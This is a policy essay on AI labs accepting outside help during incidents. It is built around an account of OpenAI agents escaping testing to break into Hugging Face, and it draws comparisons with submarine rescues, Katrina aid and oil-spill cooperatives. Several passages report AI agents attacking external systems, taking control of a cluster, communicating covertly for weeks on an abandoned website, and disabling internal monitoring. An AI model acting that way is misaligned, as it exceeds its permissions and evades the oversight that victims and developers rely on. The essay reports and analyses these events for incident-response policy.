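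Access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence, though. Before the October arrangement, Jurkovic and two METR colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company removed nothing. The reviewers had far more access the next month, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

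Neither document concerns an emergency, but an incident investigator would face the same trade-off. An investigator with deeper access sees more trade secrets, so a lab will want to remove more from the report before anyone else reads it.

### How a transport board would do it

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. The NTSB can hire outside experts and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena would protect AI developers by setting clear triggers for opening an investigation, tying its scope to the incident, giving some confidential information legal protection, and putting one agency in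 charge so that a lab doesn't face several investigations at once.

The NTSB doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft and engine, so it borrows them through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose staff or products were involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply technical people, who help establish the facts under the NTSB's lead investigator. The parties cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the board can remove a party that breaks its rules. Parties may suggest conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide on the probable cause.

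If this had applied to July's incident, the board rather than OpenAI would have picked the dates and the questions. OpenAI's engineers would still have had to explain their systems, since nobody else could. The board could have demanded the records from May and from the week after July 13. Hugging Face and JFrog could also have been parties, and combining their evidence with OpenAI's might have been the greatest benefit. METR could have served as the board's outside expert without depending on OpenAI's goodwill for future invitations.

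Under the party system, every party has a reason to steer blame elsewhere, and a board that relies on a lab's engineers to interpret a model would struggle to notice if they left something out. Subpoenas help only when investigators know what to ask for. In August the decisive request came from people who knew how to test whether a set of transcripts was complete. A new agency would have to compete with the labs to recruit people like them.

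The NTSB arrives after a plane has crashed, but an AI system may still be running, copying itself or attacking someone when investigators arrive. Responders may need to wipe a machine that investigators want to keep as evidence. Aviation rules allow people to move wreckage to rescue the injured or protect the public. An AI investigation board would need a similar exception, one that requires responders to copy the records first whenever that is safe.

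The July incident shows why early copies matter. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the cluster hosting it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

NTSB investigations also tend to be slow. A final report often takes a year or more, although the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month. OpenAI's invited experts produced 91 pages in four weeks. Invited experts could reasonably investigate first and a board with legal powers could follow, as long as the early agreement with the experts did not restrict what the board could later examine. The United States has no such board for AI, so for now only the investigation by invited experts is possible.

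### Outsiders nobody invited

Researchers who had no agreement with OpenAI found some of the most awkward evidence about it. They discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. According to Blumenthal, the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. METR had agreed not to answer certain questions, including whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. These researchers could pursue that question because they had made no such agreement. But they could not see the agents' private reasoning or OpenAI's logs, so they were poorly placed to explain why the agents acted as they did.

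Those researchers studied traces that the agents had left on a public site. Outsiders can also look for weaknesses in a company's own systems, but they need its permission. Many technology companies run bug-bounty programmes, in which they pay outsiders for reporting security flaws and usually promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. The rules typically cover which systems researchers may test and what to do if they find private data.

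Even a well-meant break-in could do considerable harm during a live incident, because responders would see an unknown intruder in their systems and have to treat it as part of the attack. An outsider who finds a flaw then can help far more by reporting it and going no further.

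## Why do institutions refuse or delay help they need?

Institutions turn help away because they want to protect their reputation or secrets, fear lawsuits, or have nobody free to direct the helpers. Several of these reasons usually apply at once, so outsiders can't easily tell which one was decisive. Refusing can also be the right choice, since a helper who arrives late or unprepared may make things worse.

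### Two Russian submarines

On August 12, 2000, torpedo explosions sank the Kursk, a Russian nuclear submarine, in 108 metres of water in the Barents Sea. Most of the 118 people aboard died within minutes, but 23 reached the stern compartment alive. The Russian navy took more than six hours to start searching and more than sixteen to find the wreck. It had disabled the submarine's emergency buoy on an earlier mission.

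The navy announced the accident on August 14 and played down its seriousness. Britain, Norway and other countries offered help, but Russia accepted only on August 16, after its own rescue craft had repeatedly failed to lock on to the escape hatch. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on August 21 and found that the compartment was flooded and nobody had survived.

Russia behaved differently five years later. In early August 2005 the AS-28, a small rescue submersible with seven men aboard, got caught on the cables of an underwater listening system off Kamchatka, in the Russian far east. Russia asked for foreign help on August 5, within about a day. Britain and the United States flew in remotely operated vehicles, and on August 7 the British vehicle, Scorpio 45, cut the submersible free, and all seven men survived.

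| | Kursk, 2000 | AS-28, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Nuclear submarine carrying cruise missiles | Small rescue submersible |
| Depth | 108 metres | 190 metres |
| Russia agreed to foreign help | After four days | Within about a day |
| The helpers' task | Open a hatch and bring people out | Cut cables |
| From agreement to result | Five days | Two days |
| Outcome | 118 dead, no survivors | Seven survivors, no deaths |

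A change in attitude explains part of the difference. The Russian public had been furious about the Kursk, and in 2005 the navy had strong reasons to avoid a repeat. But the second rescue was also much easier. The crew were known to be alive, and an unmanned vehicle small enough to be flown across the world could free the AS-28. The AS-28 held far fewer secrets than a missile submarine, although the listening system it was caught in was sensitive too. Russia also knew its helpers better by then. It had signed a submarine rescue agreement with NATO in 2003 and joined a NATO rescue exercise only weeks before the accident.

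A faster request might not have saved anyone on the Kursk. The official Russian investigation concluded that the 23 men died within about eight hours, though other estimates are two or three days. The British rescue submersible took about three days to reach the site after Russia agreed to accept it. It would probably have arrived too late even if Russia had asked for it on the first afternoon, so the case is better evidence of how a state behaves than of the harm the delay caused.

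Historians can't fully separate the navy's motives either. Embarrassment would explain why officials played down the accident and blamed a collision with a foreign submarine, while the navy's later decision to confine the Norwegian divers to the stern would fit a concern for secrecy. The navy may also have believed that its own rescue craft would work on the next attempt, and each failed dive used up more time.

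### Reputation and the stock market

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a reputation to protect with both future shareholders and state investigators. It had filed confidentially for a share offering the month before. Attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed it days later, on June 12, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). Their inquiry concerned possible harm to ChatGPT's users (Fortune, 2026).

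OpenAI nevertheless told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the break-in, though it could hardly have kept quiet for long once Hugging Face knew too. It could still control how it presented the incident, and it titled the announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which makes Hugging Face sound like a collaborator rather than the victim.

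Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI refused help to protect its reputation. Its worst delays, in May and June, came from not understanding what it had found. Reputation may matter more when nobody outside has noticed an incident, because asking for help would reveal it.

A stock market listing could give executives more reason to delay. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, listed American companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it to be material, meaning important to investors. Asking for outside help does not start the four-day period. But executives who ask a rival for emergency engineers would find it hard to argue afterwards that they thought the incident was minor, so some might wait to ask until they had decided whether it was material.

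### How much a helper has to see

The Russian navy let the Norwegian divers work on the escape hatch of the submarine Kursk but kept them away from the rest of it. A lab can also give outside helpers limited access, because different kinds of help expose different secrets.

Reading logs and transcripts doesn't require a copy of the model. METR's investigators worked for six days without access to the main model involved. Experiments on a model's behaviour require running it, which a lab can allow on its own machines. The hard cases are studies of a model's internal workings, which may need direct access to the weights, and loans of computing power that involve copying the weights to somebody else's data centre.

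Training methods are harder to keep from outside helpers than model weights. A helper who wants to know why agents cheat has to ask what the lab rewarded them for, and the answer may be valuable to a competitor. An engineer on loan from a rival lab will still know it after going back. OpenAI removed some training details from METR's published report, but the investigators had already seen them.

Restricting a helper's access can be riskier in an AI incident than it was on the Kursk, where the divers knew which hatch they had to open. At the start of an AI incident, nobody may know where the fault is, so a lab that shows a helper only one part of its systems may be withholding the part that matters. A workable compromise is to start with logs and agree in advance on what evidence would justify more access.

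Helpers' nationalities can also create a legal problem. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. A lab could therefore need a government licence before a foreign engineer on the helper's team may see certain material. The range of models covered by the rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May it said it would rescind them. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. Labs can check the nationalities of likely helpers and apply for licences before an incident, but it would be hard to do this in the few days an emergency may allow.

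### Why the first call goes to a lawyer

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) wrote in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* that American companies that suspect a cyberattack increasingly call a lawyer before they call a security firm or their insurer. The lawyer, who may advertise as a "breach coach", then runs the response. Companies do this because of legal privilege, which comes in two forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, and American courts have extended it to some outside experts whose work helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

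Neither form of privilege protects the facts, so a company still has to answer truthfully if someone asks when an intruder got in. But a forensic report also contains judgements, such as which warnings the staff missed and what they should have done. The law firm Shumaker says that without privilege, such reports are "prime targets for regulators, private plaintiffs, and shareholders".

The 2020 ruling against Capital One showed how easily a company can lose that protection. In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank. Since 2015, Capital One had been paying Mandiant, a security company, to be on call. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work but report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

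A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Capital One had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The report looked like an ordinary business document because the bank had at first paid for the work from a business budget and had given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants.

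The ruling penalises companies that prepare. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) calls the result a "Catch-22". Good security practice is to hire responders before an attack so that they can learn the company's systems and install sensors. But if the same firm continues working after the attack, a court may treat its work as routine business. Debevoise advised Capital One, so it has a stake in the argument, but the problem is real and applies directly to AI labs, where an outsider may need weeks to understand the systems.

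Companies can reduce the risk of having to disclose an investigation's findings in a lawsuit by running two investigations, as Target did after its 2013 data breach. One team worked out what had happened for business purposes, while another from the same security company advised the lawyers. In 2015 a court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. A large AI lab could afford two teams but would struggle to find enough people who understand its models to staff both.

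### What the lawyers change

Lawyers who try to protect legal privilege can make the technical response worse, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They and their colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to recommend better defences, limited direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, and preferred firms that didn't already know the client's network. They also said that some lawyers discouraged written reports altogether, and kept any that existed from most of the people who could have learned from them.

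A companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), added data on commercial relationships and tested the findings in an online workshop with practitioners. It concluded that contracts and communication rules introduced by lawyers can slow the response. It also found that insurers send much of the work to a few response firms, so the same habits spread widely.

These studies are good evidence that the practices exist. They can't establish how often the practices occur or how many hours of delay they cause, because people who agree to an interview about a problem may be those most affected by it. The practices are also largely American. Woods told The Stack that they are much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. They are still a concern for AI incidents, since most of the leading labs are in the United States.

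Schwarcz and his co-authors propose giving companies stronger confidentiality for incident response in exchange for requiring them to collect and share forensic evidence, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Under such a rule, a lab could let a helper write down blunt conclusions without having to give them to people suing the lab. But someone would have to decide which records count as response and which as evidence of negligence, and in July's incident many of the same messages were probably both.

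Helpers have legal concerns too. They may want immunity from liability before they work on a damaged system, and rivals who cooperate also have to consider competition law.

### Subpoenas during the response

OpenAI received legal demands while it was still investigating the intrusion. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman on August 3, between METR's first and second visits. They asked OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the intrusion, including material from any internal investigation, and warned of court sanctions if it failed to do so.

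The Alabama Attorney General then went further with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which demands all documents relating to the intrusion and to the tests that led to it. OpenAI must also identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. For anything it withholds as privileged, it must list the date, author, recipients and subject.

The subpoena covers documents in OpenAI's possession regardless of who prepared them, and lists "competitors" as one example. If a rival lab had sent engineers in July and they had written up their findings, OpenAI would have had to produce those notes or argue that they were privileged. A rival's lawyers would consider that risk carefully before letting its engineers help.

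California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

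The suit gives labs reasons both to disclose incidents and to keep quiet, though a cautious lawyer would conclude from it that OpenAI had disclosed too much. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made only 27 such incidents public, Xinhua reports. The larger figure is now among the most damaging claims in the complaint. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

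But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has been transparent and will keep working with Bonta's office. If the state wins on this point, withholding information will also look legally risky.

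The complaint is mainly about the testing and the alleged concealment, neither of which involves calling in outsiders, so the suit does not punish a lab for accepting help. But it shows that what a lab tells one outsider can reach another, and METR has acknowledged worrying that harsh findings could deter labs from inviting anyone in.

Rival labs now share some of this exposure. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over autonomous attacks and other losses of control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names most of the companies that could supply OpenAI with expert engineers. The co-defendants share an interest in their defence, but each also has a reason to avoid creating new documents about what went wrong at another.

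The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

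Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies, because both labs' agents escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. This uncertainty discourages labs from seeking European help during an incident, since they would have to describe it to European officials before knowing whether those officials could fine them.

Legal risk has not stopped OpenAI from working with outsiders so far. It published its technical report, which drew on METR's work, more than three weeks after the attorneys general wrote to Altman. But the largest suits were not filed until November, and there has been no comparable emergency since, so it is unclear whether labs have become more guarded.

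### Help that nobody could use

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, three weeks after the rescue of the AS-28. In April 2007, the Washington Post reported that allies had offered the United States $854 million in cash and in oil to be sold for cash, but that the government had so far used only about $40 million of it, roughly 5%, for victims and rebuilding. The government had also declined 54 of 77 recorded offers of aid from Canada, Britain and Israel.

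The actual waste was smaller than those figures. Much of the money countries pledged never arrived, and some of the rejected offers probably duplicated supplies the government already had. But officials had no good way to tell which offers to accept.

*Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened to the aid that did arrive. The State Department was responsible for coordinating foreign offers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency was responsible for accepting the aid and arranging its distribution. But the United States had never received so much foreign disaster aid, and officials had to invent procedures as they went along.

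GAO counted $126 million in cash donations. More than six months after the storm, nearly half of it was still in a Treasury account because nobody had planned how to spend it. Some food and medical supplies did not meet American rules, so the government paid to store goods it could not hand out. Agencies also failed to keep track of what they had received.

The government had accepted the aid, so pride had little to do with the problem. It also persisted after officials knew about it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Accepting Disaster Relief from Other Nations* that the government still lacked a good way to accept foreign help during the 2010 Gulf oil spill, despite the reforms that followed Katrina.

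Labs have already shown a milder form of this tendency to refuse or delay help. METR's investigators were willing to help OpenAI without pay, but the company took three visits to give them something close to the full record.

That was tolerable when investigating an incident that had already ended. During a live attack, the same staff would be trying to shut down agents while also finding desks, accounts and data for visitors. A helper's software might fail the lab's security review, much as the foreign rations failed American food rules. Even extra computing power is useless until someone moves the work onto unfamiliar machines.

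Lack of capacity to take in help is the easiest of these barriers to remove, because a lab can do it without a change in the law or a rival's cooperation. It can appoint one person to receive offers and match them to needs, set up restricted accounts in advance, and keep a separate workspace where visitors can read logs without touching live systems. A drill with real outsiders would reveal most of what is missing.

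### Good reasons to say no

Hugging Face's own staff ended the July intrusion. Outsiders helped with the forensic work, but giving them control of production systems during the attack could easily have slowed the response. Every new responder needs passwords and a briefing, and the people best able to brief them are already fighting the attack. If the lab's own team can end an attack within hours, it may be right to let them finish alone.

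Helpers can also be dangerous. In December 2025 two Americans who had worked for incident-response companies pleaded guilty to extorting businesses with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Such cases are rare, but a lab in an emergency is unusually exposed because it is hurriedly giving access to people it may never have met. Spies could also offer to help, and an honest helper with poor security would give intruders another way in.

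Help can waste more time than it saves if the helper gets the cause wrong. METR's investigators avoided drawing firm conclusions from their incomplete first batch of transcripts. A helper under pressure to produce an answer might have been less careful, and OpenAI could have spent days repairing the wrong fault. A rival would also be tempted to favour explanations that reflect badly on the requester's methods.

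Outside help could also endanger the evidence that the attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve. Outsiders are more likely than staff to delete something important, because they don't know what each machine holds.

Most of these are better reasons to choose helpers carefully and limit what they can touch than to delay the request. Help takes time to arrive, and the requester can send it home if it isn't needed. In 2005 Britain and the United States both flew vehicles to Kamchatka, and the British one, Scorpio 45, freed the AS-28 without the American ones. But if Scorpio 45 had broken down, Russia would not have had to ask for more help while seven men were running out of air.

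## How did the oil industry arrange for rivals to help in a spill?

Oil companies compete for the same oilfields and customers, but they jointly own cooperatives that keep equipment and crews ready for any member's spill. Members pay and agree on how to call for help before any spill happens. The industry designed this system mainly for oil floating on the sea. When a BP well blew out deep in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, no company had equipment ready to close it, and the well flowed for 87 days while BP, its rivals and the government improvised.

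### Three tiers of help

Spill planners decide in advance where a company should look for help. *A guide to contingency planning for oil spills on water*, from the oil industry's environmental association, IPIECA, sorts spills into three tiers by their size and their distance from the company's own facility. Tier 1 covers small local spills that a port or oil terminal can handle with its own people and equipment. Tier 2 adds help from neighbouring companies, regional stockpiles and local authorities, and Tier 3 adds national or international resources. Planners now consider more than volume, since a modest spill beside a marsh may need more help than a larger one in the open sea.

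ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills, treats the local plan as the foundation in *Contingency Planning* and recommends that any larger response be compatible with it. Outside crews then join an organisation that already exists. American officials had no such organisation to handle the foreign aid that arrived after Hurricane Katrina.

The tiers probably also make it less embarrassing to ask for help, because a terminal manager who requests Tier 3 support is following a plan that the company and its regulator approved years earlier.

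### Cooperatives that rivals own together

The largest international cooperative is Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL), which oil and gas companies own outright. A directory entry, *Oil Spill Response Limited*, lists 275 staff at 12 locations and says OSRL covers the whole world except US waters. An older profile, Energy, Oil & Gas' *Oil Spill Response Limited*, reports more than 130 member companies, including ports, refineries and drilling contractors. Members pay an annual fee for access at any hour, and by then OSRL had attended more than 350 spills in 25 years.

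Only members are guaranteed a response, according to OSRL's *Activate Us*. Non-members have to sign a separate contract, at different rates, and may get no help. A company that hasn't joined before a spill could therefore still be negotiating while its oil spreads.

OSRL does much of the time-consuming preparation before a spill happens. It keeps equipment that has already cleared customs, and it has its own Boeing 727s to carry supplies and spray dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into small droplets. OSRL's *Service Level Agreement* (2022) sets out how members call for help and what they can expect. OSRL's shareholders, which are companies that may need the service themselves, approve the agreement's terms.

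A member that calls OSRL gets OSRL's staff rather than a competitor's, so rivals can pay for one another's protection without sending engineers into one another's facilities. Responding to accidents at undersea wells takes scarcer skills, so OSRL also runs a mutual aid agreement among the members of its well service.

The United States has separate organisations for spill response, including the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), a nonprofit that the industry founded after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Under MSRC's contract with a shipping cooperative in Washington State, a company that joins the cooperative and signs the agreement can call out crews and equipment from MSRC and its subcontractors.

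### The 1990 convention

Governments made a similar arrangement among themselves after the Exxon Valdez spill. They signed the *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation* in November 1990, and it took effect in May 1995.

The convention first requires countries to prepare for spills, according to LegaCarta's *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation*. Ships and offshore platforms must have emergency plans, and each country must have a national response system with an authority in charge and a way to mobilise resources.

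Under Article 7, a country that a spill affects, or is likely to affect, can ask the others for advice, technical support and equipment. They agree to help if the spill is serious enough, but only as far as their capabilities and resources allow, so a government with its own emergency can decline. Countries also have to make it easy for ships, aircraft, people and cargo to enter, work and leave. A country that asks for help but can't afford the bill can ask the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to help find temporary finance.

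An annex to the convention sets out who pays, unless the countries have already agreed on terms or agree on different ones for a particular case. A country that requests help reimburses the helper's costs, which the helper calculates fairly under its own law and practice. The requester can cancel at any time but must cover whatever the helper has already spent or committed. A country that acts on its own initiative pays its own costs.

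The cancellation rule makes it cheaper to ask for help early. A government that is unsure whether it needs foreign ships can call them, watch the spill for two days and send them home, knowing roughly what the false alarm will cost.

### Who directed the Deepwater Horizon response

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface, in what became the largest spill ever in US waters. More than 200 million gallons reached the Gulf of Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (Ramseur, 2011).

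*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains that under federal rules a Coast Guard officer directs the response to a major coastal spill. That officer leads a joint command with state officials and the "responsible party", the company liable for the spill. On April 30, Admiral Thad Allen became the country's first National Incident Commander.

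In practice BP ran the work on the well, operating the remote-controlled vehicles at the wellhead and managing the ships above. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston to oversee BP, and one of them missed more than half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. According to the commission's *Stopping the Spill*, when senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. Both papers are staff drafts that rely partly on confidential interviews, but their accounts of BP's control agree.

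BP also paid for help outside the joint command. In early May it gave Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida $25 million each to speed up their spill plans. States and parishes spent some of that money on boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, which left less boom for the people directing the whole response. Louisiana's governor removed the state's appointed spill coordinator and took over the role, so every state decision had to go through his office.

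### What rivals and scientists added

BP asked its competitors for help within days. A specialist in runaway wells recalled that in early May BP openly told a meeting of at least 35 people, including representatives of ConocoPhillips, Exxon and Shell, that it wanted all the help it could get. BP still supplied most of the money and equipment.

| Attempt to control the well | Dates in 2010 | Result | What outsiders added |
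|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the valves on top of the well | April 21 to May 5 | Failed | Help from Shell, Exxon, Chevron and Anadarko |
| Lowering a large dome over the leak | May 6 to 7 | Icy gas crystals clogged the dome | A safety review by officials |
| Pumping heavy mud and debris into the well ("top kill") | May 26 to 28 | Failed | Modelling by government laboratories |
| Collecting oil through a loose cap and side pipes | From June 3 | Captured or burned up to 25,000 barrels a day by mid-June | A government adviser's suggestion to use the side pipes |
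| Closing the well with a tight cap | July 10 to 15 | Stopped the flow | Better sensors, geological analysis and a late review by Exxon and Shell |

Rivals' advice was hard to use at first. From mid-June the government consulted them on conference calls with thirty or more people and no agenda. One participant did not realise he had been talking to Steven Chu, the Energy Secretary. The rivals rarely saw data that BP had not published, and they worried about the legal consequences of giving advice. BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed.

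Rivals were more useful when they had a specific plan to criticise. On July 13, about two hours before BP was due to test the new cap, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. If the well was damaged underground, closing it could force oil sideways through the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. Allen postponed the test for a day so that other experts could check the risks, and overnight they concluded that the risks were manageable.

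The government scientists took weeks to become useful because few of them knew much about deepwater wells. One group worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters while the drilling regulator's staff worked on the third, and one of those staff never dealt with the group in more than two months. BP answered the scientists' questions but did not volunteer information, so they had to know what to ask for. METR's investigators had much the same problem at OpenAI sixteen years later.

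The scientists could also waste time. At their request, BP fitted a pressure gauge inside the loose cap and kept a remote-controlled vehicle busy reading it. The gauge had probably frozen, but teams from three national laboratories then tried to interpret its readings.

### The number nobody had

The responders' most damaging mistake was underestimating how fast the oil was flowing. For most of May, the government's official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but it later put the early-May flow at about 60,000. BP's head of engineering told the commission's staff that the mud-pumping attempt was unlikely to work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. When the attempt failed, BP took this as a sign of damage inside the well, which delayed plans to put a tight cap on top.

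BP's fines depended partly on how many barrels escaped, so it had a financial reason not to find out the number. It also controlled the access to the wellhead that independent scientists needed to make their own measurements. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow rate. Helpers should be able to measure the damage independently, because a requester that controls the evidence and pays according to the damage is a poor judge of how serious an incident is.

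Preparation contributed a lot to a good decision on the last night. Before BP closed the cap on July 15, it and the government had agreed how to respond to each pressure reading. Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, BP would reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500, the test could run for its full 48 hours. In between, it could run for 24 hours.

The reading was just over 6,600. The scientific advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and wanted BP to reopen the well. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, reminded them that they had agreed to wait 24 hours. A government scientist in Houston sent a phone photo of the pressure chart to Paul Hsieh, a colleague in California. By morning Hsieh had built a model showing that the reservoir was simply emptier than expected, and the well stayed shut.

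The agreed rule could not show whether oil was leaking, but it gave Hsieh time to find out. He might not have done that work if everyone had heeded a BP email that called the test results "market sensitive" and limited who could see them.

### Foreign ships and the Jones Act

Critics blamed a 1920 shipping law, the Jones Act, for keeping foreign ships away. The law reserves the transport of goods between American ports for American-built and American-owned ships. The Dutch consul general in Houston said the United States had turned down offers from thirteen governments.

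The law seems to have made little difference. The response's official *Jones Act Fact Sheet* (2010), dated July 6, says the law applies only within three nautical miles of the coast, while the well was more than 40 miles out. Dozens of foreign vessels were already helping. On June 16 the Coast Guard's on-scene coordinator exempted foreign skimmers, which collect oil from the water, as long as their home countries would do the same for American ones. The government also gave seven foreign ships advance waivers to come closer to shore in a storm.

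The government had an interest in defending itself, but the independent commission agreed that the Jones Act was not the obstacle. The Maritime Executive's *Jones Act Not Issue During Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2011) quotes the commission's finding that officials declined some equipment for practical reasons. Dutch vessels would have taken weeks to fit out and sail, and a giant Taiwanese skimmer was expensive and worked badly in the Gulf. According to Papavizas's *Presidential Commission Report on Deepwater Horizon Exonerates Jones Act*, the commission also found that Allen appeared to have granted waivers whenever anyone asked.

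Even so, the exemption for skimmers came eight weeks after the explosion. Some shipowners may have assumed the law barred them and never offered help, so they would not appear in the records of refused offers.

### The company that rivals set up afterwards

On July 21, six days after the flow stopped, Exxon Mobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1 billion on a system for containing deepwater blowouts. They set up a nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to run it. BP joined later and contributed equipment from Macondo. The company had a first version ready in early 2011, with a cap for closing a well and equipment for collecting oil if closing it was unsafe. Nonmember operators can pay for access to cover a particular well.

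The founders had strong reasons to cooperate. One company's blowout had led the government to suspend deepwater drilling for the whole industry. When drilling resumed, each operator had to show regulators that it could get containment equipment in order to receive a permit. Smaller companies could meet that requirement through a separate group run by Helix, whose ships had captured and burned oil at Macondo.

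### Protecting the helpers from lawsuits

Congress gave spill responders legal protection in 1990, when it amended the Clean Water Act after the Exxon Valdez. A person who gives "care, assistance, or advice" during a spill is not liable for clean-up costs or damage that results from what they do or fail to do. The work has to be consistent with the national spill plan or follow the federal government's directions. The protection has four exceptions:

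- It does not cover the responsible party.
- It does not apply to responses under the Superfund law, which has its own rules for hazardous waste.
- It does not cover personal injury or death.
- It does not cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

A final clause makes the responsible party liable for whatever the law excuses the helper from paying. This makes the helper's protection much easier to defend, because someone whose property a helper damages can still recover the cost from the company that caused the spill.

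After Deepwater Horizon, clean-up workers and residents sued response companies and Nalco, which made the dispersant, saying that exposure to oil and chemicals had made them ill. Because of the exception for personal injury, the responders could not rely on the 1990 protection against those claims.

Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who heard the cases, protected Nalco and the clean-up companies on other grounds. In November 2012 he dismissed the claims against Nalco, reasoning that the threat of lawsuits could make a manufacturer refuse to supply a product the government wanted to use in the next spill. In 2016 he ruled for the clean-up companies on nearly all the claims against them. He reasoned that they shared the government's immunity because they had worked under federal direction, and that federal spill law overrode the claims under other laws.

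It took the companies almost six years to win, and they won because a federal officer had been directing the work. Responders who help a company privately could not count on the same result.

Fear of liability may also distort advice. On July 28, 2010, a vice-president of a company that owned one of BP's contractors wrote to BP to strongly oppose its plan to pump mud into the closed well. A BP executive told the commission's staff that the writer had privately admitted he only wanted to limit his company's liability. The staff could not confirm this from sources outside BP. If this is true, BP had to work out whether an expert who warned it was worried about the well or about being sued.

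In countries without such a law, the company that caused the spill can instead sign an indemnity, a promise to cover claims against its helpers. *Global Perspective on Tiered Preparedness Response* (Nicoll, 2013) lists responder indemnity among the industry's joint projects, so companies were still working on it three years after the blowout.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Oil clean-up is easy to share because a skimmer works on any company's oil and its crew learns almost nothing valuable about the owner. Some help with AI incidents is similar. Labs could jointly pay for spare computing power, forensic specialists and a vetted open-weight model for reading attack logs. In July 2026, a service like this could have given a victim less well equipped than Hugging Face a private model on the first day, without any lab revealing how it trains its models.

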